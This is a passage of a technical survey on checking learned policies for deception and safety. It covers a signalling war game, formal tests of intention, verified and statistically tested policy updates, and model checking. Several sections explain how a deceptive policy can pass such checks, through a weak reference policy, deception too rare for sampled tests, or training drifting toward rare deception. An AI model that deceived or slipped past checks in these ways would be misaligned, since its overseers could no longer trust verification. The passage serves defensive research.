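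The outcome depends on whether the learner proposes the honest policy or always defending first. If the honest policy comes first, it replaces always retreating, and the check then rejects always defending. The check rejects the reversed policy as deceptive, so that policy cannot replace always retreating. If the learner draws the four policies with equal probability, it ends with the deceptive policy of always defending half the time. Under the literal listing, which proposes only the optimal policy, it does so every time.

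This happens because S's earnings come partly from its own move and partly from T's. Guaranteeing T's move makes the part from T the same under the reference and candidate policies, so the test of intention compares only what S earns from its own moves. It finds intention if S earns at least as much from those moves under the reference as under the candidate.

| S's policy | Average earned from its own move | Average in total |
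|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Always defend | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reversed | 0 | 0.2 |

Always defending scores 0.9 in the middle column. It fails the check when the reference is the honest policy, which scores 1.0, and passes when the reference is always retreating, which scores 0.1. A misleading candidate can therefore pass if some other advantage over the reference is large enough to justify choosing it without the deception. The reporting game does not have this problem, because S earns nothing directly from its reports and every policy would score 0 in that column.

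Path-specific training could supply the reference policy. It maximises exactly the middle column, so the policy it produces scores at least as high there as any candidate. With that policy as the reference, the test would find intention in every candidate, so any that misled T about φ would fail. S could then learn honest influence under the shield. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would not help if the reference itself misled T, as it would in the modified war game where S earns a point for defending regardless of its type.

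It is also unclear how the original program tests intention. The listing sets up the game with one setting before it computes what S intends, so the program may compare rewards within that setting instead of on average. If so, it finds intention in the weak setting and rejects the policy of always defending, even when the reference policy is always retreating. But the worked example compares whole policies, which suggests that the program uses averages. Comparing within each setting is fair in the war game, because S knows its type before it moves. In a game where chance intervenes after S has acted, this comparison would treat S as if it had known the outcome in advance.

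### Whether the fuller definition closes the gap

Under the definition by Ward and colleagues (2024), the set of guaranteed outcomes can be larger, and each outcome has its own settings. Always defending counts as deceptive relative to always retreating only if some set includes T's move in the weak setting, makes always retreating at least as good as always defending, and contains nothing unnecessary.

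T's move alone is not enough, since it brings the policy of always retreating only to 2.1. Something else has to make up at least the remaining 0.8, and the verdict depends on what the designer allows into the set.

If only T's move may be guaranteed, the fuller definition agrees with the simple test and the deceptive policy passes.

The formal definition, however, allows any variable in the graph, including S's own move. Suppose the set guarantees that S defends when strong and that T does not attack when S is weak. A policy of always retreating then earns 3 in both settings, which beats 2.9. Without the first guarantee it would earn 0.3, and without the second it would earn 2.8, so both guarantees look necessary and S seems to intend T's move. But guaranteeing that S defends in both settings would be enough by itself, since the policy of always retreating would then earn 2.9.

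Ward and colleagues require the set to be minimal, which can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, a set fails if fewer variables would be enough with any choice of settings. S's own move is then sufficient, so T's move drops out of the set and the deceptive policy passes. On the looser reading, only the settings already chosen may shrink, so both guarantees remain necessary and the check rejects the policy. The older definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which guarantees an outcome in every setting or in none, gives the same result as the stricter reading.

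S's total payoff causes the same difficulty as its own move. In the original graph of the war game, a single variable records everything S earns. If we guarantee that variable in both settings, the policy of always retreating earns the full 2.9, so on the stricter reading T's move is again unnecessary.

The ambiguity disappears if the two parts of S's payoff have separate variables and S's own move is excluded from the set. The set then guarantees that T never attacks and that a strong S gets its point for the right move. The table shows the payoff from always retreating under each combination.

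| What is guaranteed | Always retreating earns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 |
| T never attacks | 2.1 |
| A strong S gets its point | 1.0 |
| Both | 3.0 |

The combination reaches 2.9, which neither guarantee could reach alone with any choice of settings. It also needs T's restraint in the weak setting, without which it would earn 2.8. On both readings, S intends T not to attack, and the check rejects the policy of always defending.

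With this graph, the order of candidates no longer matters if S starts from the policy of always retreating. The check rejects the policy of always defending and the reversed policy, so S can adopt only the honest policy, and the learner keeps it from then on.

The choice of reference still matters. If S started from the reversed policy, always defending would pass even with separate payoffs, because both policies defend when S is weak and comparing them cannot show why S does so. It would be safer to compare each candidate with a set of alternatives, as Ward and colleagues' definition allows. The war game has only four policies, so a program could compare each candidate with all the others.

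### Work since 2023

No direct follow-up to the deception shield appears to have been published between 2024 and 2026, but research on shielding and on deception has continued separately. The software library by Pranger and Könighofer still shields one action at a time. Research on deception in training has mostly moved to monitors that inspect an agent's outputs.

Some researchers train agents to deceive on purpose. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* by Chen and colleagues distinguishes agents that learn to make their goals ambiguous from agents that actively simulate a different goal. Games from this research would be a harder test of a deception shield than the two games from 2023, because the learner would have many ways to mislead and would be rewarded for each.

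## Verifying each new policy during training

Sahbane and colleagues tested their shield in games small enough to list every deterministic policy. A neural network's policy depends on thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes all of them a little at a time. Researchers have built accept-or-reject training for larger problems, but only for requirements such as avoiding crashes or keeping a patient's blood sugar from falling too low. None of the systems described below tests for deception, but they show how well an agent learns when it may adopt only policies that pass a check.

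### How Revel works

Re-verifying a network after every update is usually too slow. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best tools of the time could not verify even one of its networks within half an hour. The paper's system, Revel, therefore pairs the network with a simpler policy that a verifier can check.

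The simple policy, g, divides the state space into regions and uses a linear formula to compute the action in each. To prove g safe, the verifier looks for an invariant, a set φ of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. An agent that follows g from any state in φ must also stay in φ, and therefore stay safe, even if the environment behaves as badly as the designer's worst-case model allows.

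In one of the benchmarks, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. Training goes through these steps:

1. **Start.** The designer writes a safe but weak g, for example one that stays far behind the other car, and the verifier finds φ.
2. **Lift.** The program trains a neural network f to imitate g and combines the two into a policy h. In state s, h takes the network's action f(s) if every state this could lead to is in φ. Otherwise it takes g(s).
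3. **Update.** Ordinary gradient training changes the weights of f to earn more reward. The safety of h depends only on g and φ, so no update can make h unsafe.
4. **Project.** The program looks for a new g that imitates the improved h as closely as possible and is still provably safe.
5. **Verify.** The verifier finds an invariant for the new g, and the program returns to the lift step.

The projection step searches only among policies that the verifier can prove safe. It splits one of g's regions in two, fits a new formula to each part, and keeps the split if the result imitates h more closely. While fitting a formula, the program draws a box around the current coefficients and trims it until the verifier can prove that every policy in the box is safe. If a training step moves the coefficients outside the box, the program moves them back inside.

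At run time, Revel acts as a per-action shield because it tests each action the network proposes. But its fallback g is a complete policy that the verifier has proved safe. Training keeps improving g, whereas the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues stays the same.

Revel can switch between f and g at any moment because physical safety depends only on where the agent ends up, and g can continue safely after any action that leads into φ. Deception can also depend on how policies are combined. In the war game, always defending is a mixture of two codes that are each harmless to a target who knows them, so combining acceptable policies as Revel does could produce a deceptive one.

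### What Revel gains and what it costs

Anderson and colleagues compared Revel with three other methods on ten control tasks, with five runs each. The first was DDPG, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with a penalty for violations added to its reward. The second was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected level of violations below a limit. The third was Revel with a fixed g.

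| Task | Violations per run, DDPG | Violations per run, CPO | Share of Revel's training time spent updating g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 73.7% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 90.8% |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95.1% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93.0% |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 96.5% |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 86.5% |
| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 83.2% |
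| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8.0% |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 4.9% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78.5% |

Revel's proofs rule out such violations during training, but they cover only a fixed number of steps and rely on worst-case models that Anderson and colleagues built by hand.

Revel achieved this safety with little loss of reward. It matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks, did much better on car racing and slightly worse on the other two. It beat CPO on four tasks and did slightly worse on two. Repeatedly updating and verifying g improved performance on four of the ten tasks compared with leaving g unchanged, and by a wide margin on mountain car and noisy road. In cruise control, the car with the unchanging g was the first to slow down. Revel's car closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing, while the DDPG and CPO cars hit the car in front.

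Verifying each new policy adds computing time. Pendulum and cruise control have simple safety requirements, but on the other eight tasks Revel spent an average of 87% of its training time updating g. For the noisy road in two dimensions, the five updates in each run took about seven hours in total, while training the network took 16 minutes.

### Accepting a policy on statistical evidence

A designer who has no worst-case model can test a candidate policy against recorded data. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva et al., 2019) calls a learning algorithm Seldonian if it limits the probability of returning an unacceptable solution.

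In their version for reinforcement learning, the user defines a score for the harm in each recorded history. Let H(π) be the average harm under policy π, π₀ the old policy, and π(D) the policy that the algorithm returns when given the data D. The algorithm must satisfy

Pr( H(π(D)) ≤ H(π₀) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the data, which could have turned out differently, and δ is the chance of error that the user accepts. To meet this condition, the algorithm divides the data into two parts. It uses one part to choose a single candidate, πc, and the other to calculate U, an upper confidence bound on H(πc) − H(π₀). The acceptance rule is then

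adopt πc if U ≤ 0; otherwise keep π₀.

The split matters because a candidate policy may have looked good partly by luck, and testing it on the data used to select it would let the same luck inflate the test result.

A rejection may mean only that there is too little data. Suppose the old policy causes harm on 10% of days, and the candidate causes harm on 4% of the days in a trial. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Thomas and colleagues use, gives an upper bound on the candidate's true rate by adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate, where n is the number of days. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 12.7% after 200 days and 7.9% after 1,000, so the candidate fails the shorter trial but passes the longer one with the same observed rate.

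Testing a candidate policy is harder when all the data come from the old policy. The usual solution is importance sampling, which weights each history by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the old policy. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take each of ten recorded actions, that history gets a weight of 1,024, so a few histories can determine the result.

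Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculated how much insulin to inject before a meal, each history covered one day, and the harm score measured low blood sugar. A similar algorithm without the acceptance test often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. This suggests that an acceptance test works better than a penalty, though the policy was simpler than any a clinic would use.

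The guarantee was also approximate. The supplement to the paper calls this algorithm quasi-Seldonian, meaning it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that averages are normally distributed. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the same framework, explains that strictly Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical.

Recent papers keep the same rule but use different tests. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) keeps the old policy wherever the evidence for a change is too weak. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it held the rate of wrongly adopted policies to 5% or less. *SNPL* (2025) handles several requirements at once and returns the old policy if no candidate meets them all with high confidence. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) lets the user set the risk level. It collects data with a safe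 policy, then trains an improved policy on part of the data and uses the rest for calibration.

### Changing the policy only where data support it

If an algorithm rejects a whole candidate, it also discards the parts that were improvements. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead decide separately for each action in each state. Their algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each action a occurs in each state s in the data. If the count N(s, a) is below a threshold N_min, it copies the old policy:

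π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) whenever N(s, a) < N_min.

Suppose the old policy moves left with probability 0.5, right with 0.3 and up with 0.2, and the data contain 60, 30 and 4 examples of these moves. If the threshold is 10 examples, up falls below it, so the new policy keeps up's probability at 0.2. It gives the remaining 0.8 to left or right, whichever looks better.

The aim is for the new policy's expected return to be, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a small amount ζ below the old policy's. "Safe" here refers only to reward. In the war game, SPIBB's criterion would support replacing the honest policy with always defending, which earns more. Thomas and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can define undesirable behaviour only as a drop in the main objective.

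Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5×5 grid with random slips, where the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with new data and examined the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning from the same data sometimes produced very poor policies, even from very large datasets. SPIBB's worst results stayed above the old policy's score except with the smallest datasets and a low threshold. In a helicopter simulation with a neural network, ordinary learning produced policies that were worse than the old one on average. SPIBB improved the average, and with a threshold of 8 or more it also improved the worst 10% of runs.

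These results are much better than the theory guarantees. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 on the grid with 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 8 million examples of every action in every state. The experiments used thresholds such as 20, for which the theorem's bound on the loss is more than 100, even though the highest possible return is 1. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) aims to provide the same kind of guarantee with less data, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe policy improvement with a shield.

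### What rejection does to learning

Rejecting a policy without feedback gives no direction for the next attempt. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) note in *VESPA* that developers would have to repeatedly train a new policy from scratch and verify it until one happened to pass. Returning to the old policy does not solve this by itself, because the reward has not changed and the next update is likely to lead toward the same unsafe behaviour. The deception shield has the same problem, since its published loop can propose the policy of always defending on every iteration.

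Learning can also stall even when better safe policies exist. Suppose a robot has learned a long, safe route to the left of an obstacle, and a shorter safe route runs to the right. Training changes the route gradually, so to move from left to right it must go through routes that hit the obstacle. If the check rejects all of those, the robot never switches to the shorter route. A large enough change could skip them, but large random changes to a neural network rarely produce a policy that works at all. The learner in the war game avoids this problem only because it can draw any of the four policies directly.

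Anderson and colleagues prove that Revel's average cost converges to that of the best verifiable policy, apart from some error terms. But the proof treats the verifiable policies as a vector space, in which the average of two safe policies is also safe. The average of the left and right routes runs into the obstacle, so the theorem does not rule out a stall there. One of the error terms also grows with the probability that g steps in, because the network learns nothing useful from actions it did not choose.

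A strict test can stop all progress. In the experiments by Laroche and colleagues, two of the rival methods relied on a safety test of the whole policy, and no new policy passed. If the methods had followed the test, they would have kept the old policy in every run. Yet one of them, RaMDP, was among the best performers on the grid on average. The test still had some basis, because RaMDP's worst runs on small datasets performed worse than the old policy.

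Data from a cautious policy are also narrow. The old policy on the grid took some actions so rarely that even large datasets contained them only once or twice, so ordinary learning from those data could go badly wrong. When Laroche and colleagues collected data with a uniformly random policy instead, ordinary learning became safe with 100 recorded runs. But a safety check would block random movement in a dangerous environment. SPIBB can also make gaps in the data permanent, because if the old policy never takes an action in some state, the new one won't either, and later rounds of data will never include it.

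Repeated testing creates the opposite danger, that an unsafe policy eventually passes. If 20 unsafe candidates each have a 5% chance of passing independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Later policies are then judged against that unsafe one, as in the war game when the shield starts from a poor reference. *SNPL* reduces this risk by calculating confidence bounds that hold jointly for a shortlist of candidates.

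### Using failures to guide learning

Revel uses projection to turn an unverified policy into a nearby safe one instead of discarding it. The gains over a fixed g show that this can allow learning to continue. However, the robot may still be stuck on the left side of the obstacle, because each projection proves safety only for a narrow region of policies around the current one.

A verifier can also return counterexamples, situations in which the policy fails. König and colleagues use these to improve decision trees, which are easier to verify than neural networks. Their verifier calculates, step by step, the set of states the policy can reach. If part of this set is unsafe, the program traces that part back to earlier states, because the policy can no longer recover by the time of the violation. Half of the next training episodes start from these earlier states. The new tree replaces the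 old one only if the verifier can prove at least as much about it.

König and colleagues also ran the same loop without counterexamples, so that every training episode began from an ordinary starting state.

| Measure | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing out of a valley: runs that ended with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Cart balancing a pole: steps proved safe, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
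| Cart balancing a pole: average return, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |

Most of the improvement came from continuing to train the old policy without counterexamples and keeping only versions that verified at least as well. The difference between 53 and 46 runs could be due to chance. The pole task gives clearer evidence that counterexamples help, because two rounds with them were enough to prove as many steps as ten rounds without them. However, using counterexamples reduced return more, and no run produced a proof for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory.

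Counterexamples should help most when failures are rare. One tree with a nearly perfect return dropped the pole from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so ordinary training would almost never encounter one of those states. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) reports a similar benefit for networks that certify which states are safe. On a pendulum task, training took an average of 1,563 rounds to pass verification with systematically listed counterexamples, compared with 1,934 with counterexamples found by random sampling.

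Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, object that retraining can introduce new failures and isn't guaranteed to make progress. Their program, ReachECO, edits the policy directly. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. When verification fails, the program searches backwards for the latest point at which other actions would have avoided the failure, and changes only the cells involved. Kresse and colleagues prove that this process always ends and that any controller it returns as repaired is safe for the period verified.

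In a cruise-control test, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and raised their average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. When it was told in advance which states make a crash unavoidable, it changed about 8% of the cells. Fine-tuning the same controllers on counterexamples also led to a proof of safety but changed about 97%. ReachECO still succeeded without that information, whereas a method that fine-tuned ordinary neural networks was unstable and never reached complete safety, even in simulated tests. So far, ReachECO has worked only on systems with few dimensions.

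Training can also return to situations where the agent has already failed, without waiting for a verifier. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, store a small region around the state just before each violation. With probability ε, the next episode starts in one of these regions, and ε shrinks as training continues. They report better performance, faster learning and fewer violations over hundreds of runs in simulated locomotion, power networks and robot navigation. The agent has to violate the requirement to find the regions, so this training should take place in a simulator. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) starts from a network that already appears safe in tests. It trains the network toward provable safety from a changing set of starting states, and keeps it close to the original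 to limit the loss of performance.

Extra practice helps only if failure lowers the reward, as it does when a pole falls or a robot hits a wall. In the war game, if the target attacks only when S retreats, a weak S earns more reward by defending. The deception check could report the case where S is weak as a counterexample, but more games of that kind would only teach S to defend more reliably. The designer would have to penalise the deceptive move or edit the policy directly, then check the whole policy again.

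## How much of a policy can be checked

Sahbane and colleagues' deception check tests a policy in every setting of the game. Their games have only two and six settings, but each new random fact multiplies the number. Ten independent yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. A game that lasts ten steps and draws ten new facts at every step has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. If a fact can take any value in a range, as a speed or a distance can, the settings cannot all be listed.

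Sahbane and colleagues expect that checking every setting may become intractable in realistic problems. They suggest testing a random sample of settings instead, which would no longer give certainty. Verification researchers can keep certainty in some larger problems by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once, or by merging runs that lead to the same state.

### One decision at a time

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides existing methods by how much of an agent's behaviour they cover. Step-wise verification checks whether a neural network can choose a bad action anywhere in a given region of inputs, while multi-step verification checks whether the policy and environment together can reach a bad state.

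A step-wise problem consists of a trained network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of bad outputs. The policy violates the requirement if some x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. The verifier needs no model of the environment to check this. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and its network scores the actions forward, left and right. X contains every sensor reading within a small distance of the true one, and Y contains the outputs that score forward highest.

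In most of these networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Once we know which neurons output zero, the network is a linear formula, and standard software can quickly tell whether it ever gives a bad output. An exact verifier can therefore go through the possible patterns of which neurons output zero. A network with 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ patterns, about 18 quintillion, though good verifiers rule out many of them in groups.

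The difficulty is built into the problem, because neurons can do logic. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the construction. Write relu(z) for the larger of z and 0. For a whole number x, two neurons compute

relu(x − c + 1) − relu(x − c),

which is 1 if x is at least c and 0 otherwise. Another neuron can combine m such results into a logical "and" by computing relu(g₁ + … + gₘ − (m − 1)), and 1 − g gives "not". A network can therefore encode any logical formula, and finding an input with a bad output can amount to finding values that make the formula true. That is the classic NP-hard problem. Nobody knows a method that avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

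A verifier is sound if every policy it certifies is safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every safe policy. Exact verifiers are both, but on large networks they may not finish. Faster verifiers usually give up completeness and rely on over-approximation. They calculate a set that contains everything the network can output for a region of inputs, and possibly more. If this set contains no bad output, the policy is safe in that region. If it contains some, the result is usually inconclusive, because the network may never produce them.

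Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each output x, and the network outputs the first minus the second. The true output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron calculates that both lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between −1 and 1. If outputs above 0.3 are bad, it cannot certify the network. Splitting the range of x into quarters solves this, because the bounds within each quarter are −0.25 and 0.25. But splitting each of ten inputs into quarters produces more than a million combinations to check.

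Measuring how much of a region leads to bad actions is even harder. This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Marzari and colleagues report one comparison on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, where the exact method took 6,352 seconds. A sampling method covered about 90% of the bad region in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

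Step-wise verification could help with some forms of deception. If a network took the signaller's strength in the war game as a numerical input, a verifier might prove that the network never defends below a certain strength. But this rule would still apply only to single actions, so it could not forbid the signaller to always defend while allowing both the honest code and the reversed one.

### Following a policy over time

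A policy can pass a check at every step and still fail, because small errors accumulate. Multi-step verification has to include the environment. Its main tool for finite problems is model checking, which computes what can happen in a mathematical model of a system.

Model checking avoids listing every run because many runs lead to the same state. For example, a hundred coin tosses have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but if only the number of heads so far affects the future, the model needs 5,151 states, one for each possible combination of tosses made and heads seen.

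Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, apply this to trained networks that choose actions at random. Their program starts in the first state, asks the network for its action probabilities, adds every state that could come next, and repeats this for each new state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is

Σ P(s, a, s′) · π(a | s), summed over all actions a.

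Once no new states appear, the model has no choices left, only random transitions. Storm, an existing model checker, then computes the probability of the event in question. The program only queries the network and never analyses its weights, so it is limited by the number of states rather than the number of neurons. The two largest models had 40,960 states with 270,336 transitions, and 15,625 states with 892,165 transitions. Each took about 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the model.

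One of their results shows why unlikely actions matter. In a game about climbing a wall under falling objects, checking only the network's most probable action in each state gave a collision probability of 0, while checking the full model gave 1. When the game has no length limit, even a small chance of a bad move can add up to certainty. A deception check that covered only a policy's usual actions could miss rare deception in the same way.

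Storm needs a finite list of states. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) handle continuous quantities such as speed and angle by grouping similar states into geometric shapes. They calculate the lowest and highest probability the network gives to each action in each shape, then use these ranges to derive an upper bound on the probability of failure. Verifying networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons over 6 to 20 steps took between one minute and about three hours.

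The failure bound depends heavily on the shapes used for over-approximation. In one test, an agent had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. Rectangles gave a bound of 0.63, while a proof with octagons took about as long and showed that the agent never failed. The 0.63 came entirely from over-approximation. A shield that used rectangles and rejected every policy it could not certify would have rejected this one.

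### Replacing the network with a decision tree

If a network is too hard to verify, the designer can train a simpler policy to copy it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to copy a network. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. VIPER repeatedly runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and trains a new tree on all the records. It gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward.

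The decision trees were small. A tree with 769 nodes played the Atari game Pong perfectly from a seven-number description of the screen. A simplified version of Pong needed 31 nodes, and balancing a pole on a moving cart needed three. Bastani and colleagues also measured how far the inputs could shift at five states in Atari Pong before the policy's action changed. For the tree, this took under three seconds per state. For a comparable neural network, Reluplex, a leading network verifier of the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

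The tree for simplified Pong won every test game, but the verifier found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed one bad decision near the top of the tree and then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem.

The original network did not have this flaw, though it may have had others that nobody found. A proof about a tree therefore does not guarantee anything about the network it copies, and the designer has to deploy the tree for the proof to apply. A copy of a deceptive signaller, for example, could match its moves in nearly every game and differ in the few where the signaller misleads its target.

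### What exact checks have reached since

Recent work has extended model checking to new kinds of policy without making the models much larger. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a language model as the policy. A program describes each state, such as a taxi's position and remaining fuel, in a short prompt and reads an action from the answer. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The language models generally performed worse than ordinary trained networks, but the model checker Storm could verify them. The method requires a full model of the environment and a policy that depends only on the current state. To cover a conversation, the state would have to include everything said so far, and the number of states would explode.

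Gross goes a step further and has a language model write the weights of small networks, with no training at all. Storm checks each network, and if it fails, the language model receives the result and edits the weights. The largest model had 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel:

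P≥1( ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2 ).

The U means "until", and the formula requires that, with probability 1, the condition in brackets holds until both jobs are done. All six runs ended with a network that met this requirement. In one run, the language model edited a correct network to match a list of optimal actions, which raised the network's accuracy on the listed states from 37.9% to 98.4%. But the edited network had probability 0 of keeping the condition true until both jobs were done. A single wrong move on the taxi's actual route is enough to cause this, so a high rate of correct actions is poor evidence that a policy is safe. One round of feedback from Storm repaired the network.

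Gross also took six networks that completed two jobs with certainty and checked them on three jobs. Four succeeded with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The two-job proofs were correct, but they covered only the situations that arise before the second job ends. Likewise, a proof that a signaller is honest in one game would not cover a longer version of the game.

Policies with memory are harder to check because a recurrent network carries a summary of the past from one step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that verifiers often include summaries that no real history could produce, and so report failures that cannot happen. They prove that measuring exactly how many possible summaries lead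 to a bad action is #P-hard. Their program trains a classifier to recognise summaries that the policy produces, then samples to estimate how often these lead to bad actions, within an error and confidence level set by the user. An estimate accurate to one percentage point is useful for comparing policies, but it can't rule out deception that occurs one time in a thousand.

### Sampling the settings

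Where exact methods fail, a tester can draw settings at random and run the deception check on each. Let p be the probability of drawing a setting in which the policy deceives. All n draws miss such settings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p. In the war game, S is weak with probability 0.1, so 29 samples are enough to expose the policy of always defending. If S were weak one time in a thousand, the tester would need 2,995.

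In the war game, the tester wouldn't need to sample, because they could test a weak S directly. More generally, the tester is checking whether any deceptive setting exists, so they can draw rare settings more often than they occur naturally. If S were weak in half the draws, five samples would be enough. This works only if the tester knows which facts matter. The test of intention also compares average earnings, and the tester has to correct those averages for the oversampling of rare settings.

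Deception that is hard to find by sampling may also earn little. If S is weak with probability w, always defending earns 3 − w and the honest policy earns 3 − 2w, so the gain from deceiving is w. A policy that misleads T one time in a thousand gains 0.001 per game. But if the stakes in that one game are a thousand times higher, the average gain is 1, and training strongly rewards the deception. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long periods among the field's open problems.

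The 95% applies to a single candidate, but a learner proposes many. If 20 deceptive candidates each have a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. With 100 candidates, it is above 99%.

An optimiser makes this worse because it keeps the highest-reward policy that passes the check. In the war game, always defending earns slightly more reward than the honest policy, so the learner will switch to always defending the first time it passes. Policies that deceive rarely are also more likely to pass. With 29 samples, a policy that deceives in 10% of settings passes about 5% of the time, and one that deceives in 1% of settings passes about 75% of the time. Training can therefore drift toward rare deception even though the learner has no objective of evading the check.

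Reusing the same sample for every candidate is especially risky. A policy that deceives only in settings outside the sample will pass every time, and so will later candidates that resemble it. The tests are no longer independent, so running more of them adds no protection.

The tester can solve much of this problem by drawing new settings for each candidate and testing each one more strictly. To keep the overall chance of a mistake below 5% for 20 candidates, each test can have only a 0.25% chance of missing a deceptive policy. This takes 57 samples per candidate instead of 29 for p = 0.1, and 5,989 instead of 2,995 for p = 0.001. Even 10,000 candidates would need only about 12,200 samples each at p = 0.001. The guarantee holds even if the learner chooses each candidate based on earlier results. But the tester has to choose p in advance, and the guarantee does not cover a policy that deceives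 less often than that.

### What a deception check needs beyond a safety check

A safety check runs the policy in its environment and looks for a bad state. A deception check also needs a model of the target, T, that includes more than T's policy. In the war game, T's policy maps S's move to a reply. The test of belief depends on what T would do if it saw S's type. T never sees that type, so its policy doesn't contain the answer, and the program has to infer it from T's goals. Similarly, a record of a person's past behavior may not show what they would do if they knew something that had been hidden from them.

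The check then has to replay each setting with changes. For one proposition, it needs at least six runs:

- the game as S and T actually play it
- two runs in which T learns that the proposition is true or false
- two runs in which S learns the same
- one run in which S follows the reference policy and T's move is guaranteed.

In each setting of the reporting game, the first and last runs are used for every proposition, and each proposition needs four more. With six settings and three propositions, the game takes 6 × (2 + 3 × 4) = 84 runs, whereas a safety check would take six.

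The designer also has to list the propositions that matter, because the number of possible propositions grows quickly. The six combinations of X and Y in the reporting game allow 2⁶ = 64 logically different propositions, including one that is always true and one that is always false. Five yes-or-no facts allow more than four billion.

| What the deception check needs | What the verifiers described here supply |
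|---|---|
| Coverage of every setting | Model checkers cover models of up to some tens of thousands of states. Step-wise verifiers cover continuous regions, but only for one decision. |
| A model of the target | A model checker can include a target with a fixed policy as part of the environment. The designer has to write it. |
| Counterfactual runs | A model checker can analyse a changed game, but it does not match the random draws in one version with those in another. |
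| Propositions | The designer can attach labels to states, but no tool proposes which beliefs to test. |
| A reference policy | None. |

Matching the random draws is mostly an engineering problem. If all chance events happen at the start, as in the war game, the program can store the setting as part of the state and check each version of the game from there. If chance also acts later, the program has to run two versions side by side with the same draws, as Clarkson and Schneider do when they check two copies of a system as one. This can square the number of states, so the 16,496-state taxi model would have up to 272 million pairs, far more than the number of states in any model described here, although many pairs would never occur.

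Modeling the target is harder. If T learns how S behaves, every new candidate policy changes T's best reply, so the program has to solve for that reply before it can check the policy. Marzari and colleagues note that strategic opponents change both what verification means and how difficult it is, and their formal definition for several agents covers only teams that share a goal. Today's model checkers could probably support an exact deception check for a fixed target and a few thousand states. The war game is still easy to solve by hand when the target adapts, but the tools described here offer no general method for that case.

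## Deception checks in language-model training

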